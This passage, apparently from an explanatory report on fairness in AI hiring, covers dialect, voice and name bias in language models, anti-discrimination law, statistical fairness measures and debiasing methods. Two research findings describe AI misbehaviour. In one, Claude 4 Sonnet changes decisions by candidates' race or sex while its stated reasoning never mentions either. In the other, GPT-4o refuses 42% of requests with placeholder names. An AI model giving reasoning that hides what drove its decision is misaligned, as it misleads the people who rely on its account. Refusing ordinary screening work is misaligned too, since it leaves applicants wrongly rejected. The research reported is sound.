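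The researchers tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the stereotypes. No court decides cases this way, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that the models consistently treated speakers of African American English worse.

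When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, it gave only positive descriptions, but its strongest associations with African American English were all negative. Training on human feedback had improved what models said about the named group without clearly changing how they judged the dialect. The researchers suggest that developers knew to correct open racism but did not include examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and Standard American English equally.

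The pattern has persisted in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 15 short introductions, each in both dialects with the same content, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. When asked whether the person was hireable, the models answered "yes" less often for African American English, by 30.5 percentage points on average. All 19 models showed a gap in this direction, and it was statistically significant in 14.

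An employer could perhaps justify wanting standard English from someone who will write to customers, but not inferring people's character or ability from their dialect. Yet 16 of the 19 models were less likely to judge speakers of African American English intelligent, and on average the models also rated them as less self-disciplined.

In a separate experiment with names, the same 19 models all rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average. This fits the reversal that Gao and colleagues found. An employer that tested its software only with names could conclude that the software favoured Black applicants, even while it marked down those whose writing showed their dialect. Törnberg suggests, much as Hofmann and colleagues do, that developers may have corrected bias based on names, which is the easiest kind to check, and little else, but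 he did not test this. He also built the texts by applying dialect features systematically. A real cover letter may contain fewer of them, so the dialect gap could be much smaller in practice.

The way an employer asks for a judgement may matter too. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each pair written in two dialects, for traits such as intelligence and politeness. When a model rated each tweet separately, most differences between the dialects were small or moderate. When it saw both versions together, the differences usually grew, and in DeepSeek-V3 they rose by about half on average. This is a concern for recruiters who ask a model to rank applicants against each other. However, the increase was not consistent in other versions of Llama, one of the three models.

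### Voice

A recorded voice reveals even more about a speaker than writing does, and the speaker can do less to hide what it reveals. Some newer models process sound directly, without first turning it into text. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these models with 1,370 recordings of men and women saying the same things, matched for accent, length and age range. The models had to choose which of two terms, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", and "logical" or "emotional", better described the speaker.

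Gemini Pro 2.5 showed the strongest bias. The odds that it chose the stereotypically male occupation were about 1.9 times as high for a male voice as for a female one. If it had labelled 50 of every 100 women as lawyers, for example, it would have labelled about 65 of every 100 men as lawyers. When it received the same words as text with a man's or a woman's name attached, the ratio fell to about 1.3. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias. Models that were poor at recognising a speaker's sex tended to show little bias, which makes sense because a model has to detect a speaker's sex to stereotype by it.

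Pitch was part of the cause. Gemini Pro chose stereotypically female occupations for 49.9% of the lowest voices and 68.2% of the highest. In the test with adjectives, the researchers electronically lowered the pitch of the highest voices to match the lowest, and the difference disappeared in every model tested. A man with a high voice could therefore face the same bias.

The models were guessing a stranger's occupation from everyday speech, not assessing applicants. More lawyers than legal assistants are men, so a guess can reflect real statistics without implying that women would make worse lawyers. The results are still a warning for anyone who uses such a model to score interviews. When it described pairs of speakers, Gemini Pro used "authoritative" and "analytical" more for men, and "engaging" and "collaborative" more for women. An employer could remove pitch by giving the model a transcript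 instead of audio, but dialect would remain, and transcription can introduce errors like those D.K. alleged against Intuit and HireVue.

### What the duty covers

If software can sort people by group without data on group membership, it matters whether fairness concerns only what a decision-maker considers or also the effects of the decision. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, discusses several reasons for each position.

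Those who think fairness means ignoring group membership can argue that each applicant is entitled to be assessed on her own qualifications, by the same criteria as everyone else. If an accountancy firm needs people with a credential that fewer members of one group hold, the firm did not cause that difference and treats nobody worse for belonging to the group. Government can address the causes through schools and taxes, instead of placing the burden on whichever employer happens to be hiring. A duty to avoid unequal effects would also give employers a reason to count people by race and sex and adjust their criteria until the numbers looked right. An applicant who lost a job because of that adjustment could fairly complain that her group had counted against her.

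Their opponents argue that ignoring the label no longer achieves its purpose. If a criterion does little for the employer but keeps out one group, using it has much the same result as excluding the group openly. Lack of intent doesn't make the victims any better off. Checking effects can also expose an employer that chose a neutral-looking rule in order to exclude a group. On this view, unequal effects are wrong only if the decision-maker cannot justify them, so results need not be equal. The accountancy firm may keep its credential if the work requires it. And an employer can often reduce a disparity without treating any individual differently by race. Texas takes this approach in university admissions by guaranteeing places at state universities to students in the top 10% of their high school class, which helps able students from poorly funded schools whatever their race.

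If a record of paying rent on time predicts repayment as well as postcode does, with a smaller racial gap, the bank loses nothing by switching to it. Even someone who cares only about relevant qualifications then has little reason to defend using postcode. A hard disagreement remains when postcode improves the predictions and nothing else can replace it, because either the bank or the reliable borrowers in South will be worse off.

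Whether people object to a rule that disadvantages a group without naming it depends partly on why they think discrimination is wrong. If discrimination is wrong because it involves prejudice or demeans people, an accurate rule adopted in good faith may be acceptable. If it is wrong because it makes people suffer again for an earlier injustice, as Hellman argues, such a rule can be wrong even when adopted in good faith.

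Even for people who want decision-makers to ignore race, deleting the label is not enough, because software that can rebuild race from other features may not be ignoring it in any useful sense. Testing for this usually requires data on race, as the two versions of the postcode example show. The sensible version of their position therefore allows a bank to use such data for testing but not in individual decisions.

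### The current law

US federal policy has moved sharply towards the view that only the treatment of individuals counts. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement a low priority. As a result, the EEOC decided to close most charges based solely on unintentional discrimination. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own rules against disparate impact in federally funded programmes.

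An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as Congress amended it in 1991, prohibits employment practices with a disparate impact unless the employer shows that they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, a worker can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less impact. Workers can still bring such claims in court themselves, and many states have similar laws. The main change for an employer is that a federal agency is much less likely to pursue the case. The Constitution offers less help, because under *Feeney* an equal protection claim requires proof of a discriminatory purpose.

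EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, and a claimant need not prove intent. Under the equality directives, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group is justified only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. The rules on race and sex cover access to goods and services as well as employment, whereas those on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only employment. An older applicant can therefore use EU equality law to challenge a neutral rule that keeps them out of a job, but must rely on national law to challenge one that denies them a loan. The EU's AI Act also classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Kitahara and Yamaguchi explain that this classification brings duties on risk management, data and human oversight.

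The EU's highest court considered a case much like the postcode example in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, to prevent tampering, it said, while meters elsewhere were under two metres up. The court held that this could be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination unless the company showed that the high meters were necessary. The complainant, a shopkeeper in the district, was not Roma, but the court allowed her to rely on the rule because she had suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours.

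## Measuring equal treatment when there may be no right answer

Anyone who wants to know whether a system treats groups equally has to decide what to count. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven statistical tests that people have proposed as requirements of fairness. Most of the disagreement concerns four ideas:

- **Equal selection rates.** The system recommends the same share of each group.
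- **Calibration.** A given score corresponds to the same real frequency of the trait in every group. If 70% of the men who score 0.7 can do the job, so can 70% of the women who score 0.7.
- **Equal predictive value.** Of the people the system recommends, the same share in each group has the trait.
- **Equal error rates.** The false positive rate and the false negative rate are the same in each group.

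The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system judges to have it, or FP ÷ (FP + TN), where FP is the number of false positives and TN the number of true negatives. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses, or FN ÷ (FN + TP), where FN is the number of false negatives and TP the number of true positives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate differently, as the number of false positives divided by the number of people the system predicts to have the trait. Statisticians usually call that figure the false discovery rate, and it equals 100% minus the predictive value.

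Whether a false positive or a false negative hurts the person depends on the decision. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* notes that when a court scores a defendant for risk, a false positive is bad for the defendant and a false negative is good. The reverse is true for a job applicant, because the trait being assessed is ability.

A system can have calibration without equal predictive value, or equal predictive value without calibration. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traces the difference to how scores are spread within each group. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.6. If most of the men above that line score about 0.9 and most of the women about 0.7, a larger share of the selected men will be able to do the job, even though every score is accurate.

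### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 500 in the first group and 200 in the second are qualified. In both groups the system recommends 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of those it recommends are qualified.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 100 | 40 |
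| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An unqualified applicant from the first group is four times as likely to get through as an unqualified applicant from the second. This is not a flaw that better programming could remove while leaving the other figures as they are. Chouldechova gives the equation that connects them, in which *p* is the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the two error rates:

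FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000, the system recommends 1,000 × *p* × (1 − FNR) qualified applicants. For each of them, it also recommends (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV unqualified applicants. Dividing the number of unqualified applicants it recommends by the total number of unqualified applicants, 1,000 × (1 − *p*), gives the false positive rate. This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for the second. If two groups have the same predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the system never recommends an unqualified person.

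The employer could instead equalise the error rates, but it would then have to recommend 160 of the 800 unqualified applicants in the second group, along with the 160 qualified ones. In the first group, 80% of recommended applicants would be qualified, but only 50% in the second. A recruiter who noticed this would start to discount recommendations from the second group. Equal selection rates would make those recommendations even less reliable, because the employer would have to include at least 300 unqualified people from the second group to recommend 500 from each.

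The conflict came to public attention through COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled black people high risk almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that black and white defendants with the high-risk label reoffended at about the same rate. Both were right, because ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe compared predictive values.

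Chouldechova analysed the same records, which cover 6,150 black and white defendants. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If the predictive value and the false negative rate had been equal for both groups, this difference in reoffending alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The real gap was larger, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did. A large imbalance remained when Chouldechova raised the threshold for "high risk", which some critics said ProPublica had set too low.

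### Which measure matters

Hedden argues that most of the eleven tests are not requirements of fairness. He imagines giving each person a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then sending each person at random to room A or room B. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm ignores the rooms, so it can hardly be unfair to people because of their room.

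Now suppose room A contains twelve people with 75% coins and eight with 12.5% coins, while room B contains ten with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. If the coins land heads at their labeled rates, ten people in each room get heads. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. The selection rates and predictive values also differ. Room B has more mistakes because its coins are closer to even and so harder to predict. Since a fair algorithm can fail these tests even with equal base rates, Hedden concludes that fairness does not require passing them. Calibration is the only one of the eleven tests that the algorithm cannot fail.

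He also gives a positive reason for calibration. Without it, a recruiter would have to treat the same score as stronger evidence for a man than for a woman, or the reverse. He does not claim calibration is enough for fairness, and he accepts that failing the other tests may be some evidence that something is wrong.

Calibration isn't enough to show equal treatment. The bank that judged loan applicants by postcode had scores that were perfectly calibrated by race, because Black and white applicants from the same postcode repaid equally often. Yet the bank refused 78% of the Black applicants who would have repaid and 18% of the white ones.

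Calibration can also require software to use group membership. Suppose the labels fall off the coins, and all anyone knows is that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30%. The only way to give calibrated scores is to score people by room. Hedden would be inclined to score by room and give up the rule that software must not have access to people's group membership.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues against the idea that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everybody. People belong to many groups at once. In one of Hu's examples, a tool calibrated by race and by age but not by sex gives a score of 8 to Emily, who is white and 20 years old. The predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people with that score and 80% of 20-year-olds with it, but for 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20. Deciding which figure applies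 to Emily is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem, and calibration by race does not solve it. No imperfect tool can be calibrated for every group, because the people it gets wrong can always be defined as a group. Developers can check more groups, but Hu thinks this improves accuracy without guaranteeing that any two people's scores mean the same thing.

A defender of calibration can still make the narrower claim that it stops a tool from systematically overrating one race or sex compared with another. An employer would want to know, for example, that its scores do not overrate men. But this claim is about averages, so Emily cannot infer from it that her own score is right.

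Another objection, made by Hellman (2020) in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, is that calibration and predictive value concern what a judge or recruiter should believe about someone, while fairness usually concerns what they should do. To choose an action, they must also decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. Babic and Johnson King (2023) build a theory on this point in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*. They argue that fairness depends on whether the decision-maker cares equally about people in different groups, and that unequal concern appears as a different threshold for each group.

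Someone who wants to minimise the total harm from hiring mistakes should hire an applicant when the chance that she is able exceeds *c* ÷ (*c* + *r*), where *c* is the harm of hiring an unable person and *r* the harm of rejecting an able one. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. A recruiter who applies that threshold to men but requires a 67% chance from women is acting as if rejecting an able woman were only half as harmful as rejecting an able man.

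Outsiders can rarely observe a recruiter's thresholds, so they look at the balance between false positives and false negatives. According to the encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference in this balance between groups as initial evidence of unfairness. Hellman also finds it suspicious, because the data may be biased or the tool may compound an earlier injustice, but she does not treat it as proof of unfairness. The coin example supports her caution. The algorithm uses the same 50% threshold in both rooms, yet the false positive rate is three times the false negative rate in room A and equal to it in room B.

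The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone judge a model by whether its developers could make it more accurate for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of accuracy for others. Lazar's conference handout *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) adds that the reason for poor performance matters. Exam-monitoring software that works badly for students with darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal, is worse than software that performs poorly because one group is harder to predict. The organisation's power also matters, so a state has less excuse than a small contractor.

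On this view the coin example is harmless, since the rooms have no history of injustice, nothing is at stake, and nobody could predict room B any better. Lazar and Stone object to drawing general conclusions from it, because an example that leaves out injustice may also leave out what makes unequal accuracy wrong. Their view seems the better guide for an employer, who has to deal with real groups and can often collect better data about them. But applying the principle requires someone to decide which groups count, which the handout leaves open, and how much of a decline is disproportionate.

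All these tests assess only the decision itself. Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that this is why the conflict between them seems so hopeless. A perfectly accurate risk tool would pass the tests of calibration, predictive value and error rates at once. It would still lead courts to jail a larger share of black defendants before trial, because discrimination has put more black people in circumstances that lead to crime. Green proposes reducing both the disparities that exist before the decision and the harm that an unfavourable decision does. In college admissions, for example, governments could share school resources more equally and create more routes to a comfortable life without a degree.

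The first proposal is mainly for governments, because most employers can do little about schools. Employers can act on the second, for example by letting rejected applicants reapply after a month instead of a year. Neither proposal removes the need to choose a measure of equal treatment now, because somebody still has to decide who gets this month's interviews.

People do not always seem to think that a fair system must be equally accurate for every group. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people about an imaginary system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on the first race was 88% accurate and a model trained only on the second was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of a combined system that was 88% accurate for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for the first and 78% for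 the second. They tended to judge it fairer to preserve the difference when the separate models differed in accuracy, but preferred equal accuracy when there was no difference or they had no information about one. The researchers recruited mostly through a university computing department, student residences and data-science groups, so the result may not hold for the general public.

### When the record is an opinion

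Every measure of equal treatment except selection rates requires someone to know who really has the trait being judged. Doctors can usually establish whether a patient has cancer, but there is no comparable way to establish whether an applicant has leadership potential. In practice, the "right answer" is often a manager's recorded judgment.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in each of two groups are able to do a job. Managers recorded this correctly for the first group, but in the second they recorded only 400 of the 500 as able. An employer trains a model that reproduces the records perfectly. Measured against those records, the model has error rates of zero in both groups and a predictive value of 100%, and it is calibrated. But it rejects 100 able people, all from the second group.

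A model that correctly identified every able person would do worse on the same tests. The table shows how each model would look to someone who had only the managers' records for the second group.

| Second group | Model that copies the records | Model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 400 | 500 |
| Apparent predictive value | 100% | 80% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 0% | 17% |
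| Able people it rejects | 100 | 0 |

The better model appears to favour the second group, because the records list 100 of the people it recommends as unable. An employer that trusted the tests would replace it with the worse one. For the copying model, only the selection rate differs between the groups, at 50% in the first and 40% in the second. But the same gap would appear if the managers had been right and fewer people in the second group were able. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the records. Avery and colleagues used such evidence when they compared interview scores with applicants' careers a year later.

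The problem also affects records that look like facts. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but researchers usually have data only on arrests. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, the gap between crimes and arrests will differ between groups. The definition of the outcome also matters. Tong and colleagues report rearrest rates of 21% for black defendants and 12% for white ones in the COMPAS data, far below Chouldechova's 51% and 39%. A group's base rate therefore depends partly on how the cases were collected and counted. Choosing a better outcome to predict can reduce the problem, so it is a matter for the system's designers.

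With an instructed language model, there may be no records to check its judgments against. An auditor who wants error rates then has to create a right answer, perhaps by asking experienced recruiters to rate the same CVs. If two recruiters agree on only 70% of the CVs, a model that matches the first perfectly will be "wrong" about 30% of them according to the second, so its error rate measures disagreement with a particular person. If error rates differ between groups, the model might be biased, the recruiter might be, or both.

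### Whether a score measures what it claims to

In psychology, a construct is a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as conscientiousness. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct and not something else. The encyclopedia's example is a law school that wants students with legal ability but cannot observe that ability before they arrive, so it relies partly on an admissions test. The test score differs from legal ability, even if the two are correlated.

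Researchers test validity with several kinds of evidence. People who score high for conscientiousness should also score high on other good measures of it, and should behave conscientiously later, for example by meeting deadlines. The score should not change with things unrelated to the trait. The video tool whose scores rose when reporters added a bookshelf to the background failed that check. Consistency alone is weak evidence of validity, because software that rated people's honesty by their height would also give each person the same score every time.

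Evaluators should check that a label is valid before comparing groups, because a false positive rate for "trustworthy" is meaningless if the label does not track trustworthiness. This check matters most for software that judges people from their faces or voices.

Most systems for recognising emotion learn from pictures or recordings that people have labelled, so they learn what observers think an expression shows. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed whether observers can correctly judge emotions from expressions. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but their expressions vary greatly between cultures and situations, and the same expression can accompany different emotions. Someone who scowls may just be concentrating. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average correlation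 of 0.30 (where 1 would be a perfect match) between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed the expected expression.

Expressions also seem to carry real information. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Each type of expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and about 70% of these associations held across twelve regions, so expressions are unlikely to be arbitrary. But the study did not measure what the people in the videos felt, and a pattern across millions of videos is weak evidence about any one applicant.

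The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Lauren Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Both assigned more negative emotions to black players than to white players, and one rated black players as angrier even when they smiled as much as white players did. Newer systems may do better, but an employer could not confirm this without knowing how angry the people in its test pictures really were.

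The evidence that software can judge personality depends on what counts as the right answer. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, trained models on more than 1,000 mock interviews. Models trained on interviewers' ratings of personality agreed reasonably well with other interviewers and had some success in predicting academic results. There was little evidence that models trained on people's descriptions of themselves were valid. Interviewers' ratings are impressions, which may capture things that people do not admit but also include whatever prejudices the interviewers have.

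Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) did find a link between still photographs and self-descriptions. They trained software on pictures of about 12,000 people who had completed a personality questionnaire. Given two people at random, the software could tell which scored higher on a trait 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An employer that relied on it to choose between pairs of applicants would pick the wrong one 42 times out of 100. The participants supplied their own photographs, so some of the information may have come from how they chose to present themselves.

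Trustworthiness is harder still, because it depends partly on what the person judging needs from the other. A 2022 meta-analysis by Foo, Sutherland and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between how trustworthy people's faces looked and how they behaved or scored on related measures, so appearance accounted for about 2% of the variation. People still act on how trustworthy a face looks. Wilson and Rule (2015) compared the faces of men convicted of murder in Florida and found that those sentenced to death looked less trustworthy to strangers than those sentenced to life imprisonment. The same was true among men whom courts later exonerated. Software trained on such decisions would learn to treat the face as evidence of guilt, and its predictions would match the records well.

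### When the duty is not to automate

If a score does not measure the trait it is meant to measure, making it equally accurate for every group will not give rejected applicants a good reason for their rejection. The remaining question is how much evidence a deployer needs before it may use a score. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that decision-making systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures raise problems serious enough to make them presumptively illegitimate. On this approach, whoever wants to use such a system has to show that it deserves an exception, and critics do not have to prove that it fails.

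An employer owes applicants a relevant assessment whether a person or an AI system makes it, so the fact that human interviewers also read faces does not justify automating the practice. An employer that doubts its interviewers' intuitions can ask applicants to do a sample of the work, which tests the ability directly. Automating those intuitions could also exclude the same applicants from many jobs if many employers bought the same product.

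A better defence is that a weak measure can still be useful. A bank that makes a million loans may profit from a signal that is right 58% of the time, and if the signal is real, using it will reduce the total number of mistakes. This argument has some force where the stakes are low or the signal adds a little to much better evidence. It is weak where a low score alone excludes someone from a job, because the bank or employer benefits on average over many decisions, while the person wrongly rejected bears the full harm of the error.

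Sometimes an opinion is the right answer. If a job consists of putting callers at ease, callers' ratings are direct evidence of how well someone does it, and software that predicted those ratings would have some validity. The employer would still have to check whether callers rate people lower for having a foreign accent, because callers' prejudice does not make an applicant less able.

The duty not to automate is therefore strongest when a score decides something important, nobody has shown that it predicts anything except other people's impressions, and the deployer has no independent way to check. Inferring honesty from a face meets all three conditions, while predicting typing speed from a typing test meets none. A company that doesn't yet know whether its product meets these conditions should test it before using it to reject people, because applicants who are wrongly rejected won't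 get those jobs back if the product is tested later.

The EU's AI Act goes further and prohibits the sale or use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. According to its preamble, the scientific basis is doubtful because expressions vary between cultures, between situations and even within one person. The preamble also notes that workers and students have less power than the institutions that would watch them. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

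The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education has an exception for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, interpret the exception narrowly, so an employer cannot use it to monitor staff for stress or burnout in general. Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions under the Act, so the ban does not cover systems that detect drowsy drivers. The guidelines treat job applicants as protected by the workplace ban. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so it does not apply to software that looks for emotion in the wording of a cover letter. A call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees', because the customers are not at work there. Outside workplaces and education, the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk instead of prohibiting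 it.

The ban also does not mention personality. An employer in the EU may not use software to infer from an applicant's voice that she is anxious today, but it appears the employer may still use software to infer that she is an anxious person, subject to the rules for high-risk recruitment systems. The evidence for inferring personality from voice is no stronger than the evidence for inferring emotion.

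## Designing a system that judges people fairly

How a system treats different groups depends on decisions its builders make before it judges anyone. They choose what it predicts, which past cases it learns from and what information about each person it may use. They then decide how to train or instruct it, where to set the pass mark, who reviews the results and what to offer people it cannot judge well. Early mistakes are hard to fix later, because changing the pass mark does not correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

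### What to predict, and from what

Builders tend to predict whatever they have records of. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, uses AI to recommend candidates to its own recruiters, who contact them about vacancies. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that Jobindex does not know whom employers eventually hire. It trained its recommender on candidates' feedback when recruiters contacted them. This feedback shows whether a job appealed to a candidate, but not whether she would have been good at it.

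Other outcomes are flawed too. A manager's rating may reflect prejudice, and length of service can mislead because people leave sooner when a workplace treats them badly. Comparing two imperfect outcomes helps. If women in a call centre get lower ratings than men but solve as many customers' problems, the employer has reason to distrust the ratings.

Past records also leave people out. An employer knows how well its staff perform but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed. If its recruiters turned away nearly everyone without a degree, a model would learn little about how such people perform, even from ten more years of records collected the same way. The employer could learn more by hiring a few applicants whom the model would reject, though some of them may perform poorly.

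Old records can also preserve habits that an organisation has since tried to break. Jobindex removed names and photos from its recruiters' search results in 2021, but its recommender, introduced in 2023, still recommended too few women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that it may have learned this from records from the years when recruiters could see candidates' names and photos.

When choosing inputs, builders can train the model with and without each feature and compare how much the feature improves predictions with how much it widens the gap between groups. The wording of the job advertisement is also an input. Kitahara and Yamaguchi had six small language models rate how well advertised jobs suited various candidates. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the ratings of women, and cooperative wording partly reversed this. The job titles also changed, so they may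 explain some of the effect. In a separate test that kept the titles the same, phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the ratings of candidates who were not white. Rewriting an advertisement costs almost nothing, so it is sensible to try this first.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

There is rarely one best model. If builders train the same algorithm twice with slightly different inputs or random starting values, they may get two models that are equally accurate but wrong about different people. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, of whom 250 men and 250 women are qualified. Two models each accept 50 unqualified people and reject 100 qualified ones. The first rejects 30 qualified men and 70 qualified women, while the second rejects 48 and 52. The employer can use the second without losing accuracy, but it will only find that model if it looks for alternatives.

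To search, builders can train several hundred versions, discard any that fall more than, say, half a percentage point below the best accuracy, and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups. They can also build the aim into training by having the algorithm minimise

prediction error + λ × gap between groups,

where λ is a number that sets how much the gap matters. They raise λ until accuracy starts to suffer noticeably. Either way, they should test the winner on applicants who played no part in the search, because a few of several hundred models will look fair by luck.

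An employer that rents a language model cannot retrain it, but it can run a similar search over different models, instructions and ways of asking the question. US disparate-impact law also gives employers a reason to search. But a search cannot correct biased labels, because it will reject a correct model whose judgments differ from them.

### Three ways to reduce bias in a language model

The easiest way to reduce bias in a language model is to tell it to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of principles. They gave models real résumés with names that signalled race and sex and asked whether to interview each candidate. When the models had little information beyond the résumés, the instructions reduced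 the racial and sex gaps in interview recommendations to close to zero.

To make the task more realistic, the researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same anti-bias instructions, the gap between Black and white candidates' interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in one model, Mistral Small. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points. They always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted every phrase about diversity from the company description.

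Small changes in the task had unpredictable effects. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when the researchers also asked for the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

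Another method is to hide cues such as names. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared this with telling models to disregard names and sex. They tested five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, making versions of each with twelve male and twelve female names. On a scale of 1 to 10, the models scored the female versions 0.16 points higher on average. The instruction reduced this gap only to 0.14, which was not a statistically significant change. Removing the names eliminated almost all of the gap.

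That last result was inevitable, because the male and female versions were identical without names. It shows that the models were responding to the name, but a real CV contains other clues to an applicant's identity. When Karvonen and Marks added a college alumni group to résumés without names, models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges such as Howard and Morehouse. Hiding names can also cause new problems. GPT-4o refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name, and an employer whose software treated a refusal as a rejection would reject those applicants for no reason.

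The third method changes how the model processes the text. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Karvonen and Marks looked for the pattern in these numbers that distinguishes one group from another and set it to a neutral value. They did this as follows:

1. They ran the model on invented scenarios about people of different groups and averaged the activations for each group.
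2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, and scaled the result to a length of one. This gives a direction, *u*, that represents race or sex.
3. They found the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
4. Whenever the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*, where *v*·*u* is the position of *v* along *u*.

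If white candidates' average position along the race direction is 4 and Black candidates' is 2, the formula moves every résumé to the midpoint, 3, without changing the rest of the activation. The researchers chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero left some models unable to give valid answers.

This intervention reduced the gaps in four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and edit, to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked on the résumés that mentioned colleges, although the researchers had derived the directions from other signals, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. Two models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a percentage point, but the scores of two versions of Gemma 3 fell by 1.1 and 3.7 points.

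Editing activations has the best results of the three methods but the least testing. Karvonen and Marks tested only for bias between Black and white candidates and between men and women, and they did not include detailed job descriptions. An employer that rents a closed model cannot edit its activations, although the model's developer could. Hoffstedde and colleagues could not test the method on newer closed models because they lacked the same access.

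Later evidence on fairness instructions is mostly discouraging. Keita and colleagues found that giving a model the role of an HR expert trained in fairness narrowed the salary gap between men and women in some models and widened it in others. But they also cite a study in which a version of GPT customised with diversity principles showed less bias against disabled candidates, so instructions can sometimes help. An employer should hide names where it can and treat an instruction as an extra precaution. It should also test the full prompt it intends to use, including the company description.

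### Whether correction is itself discrimination

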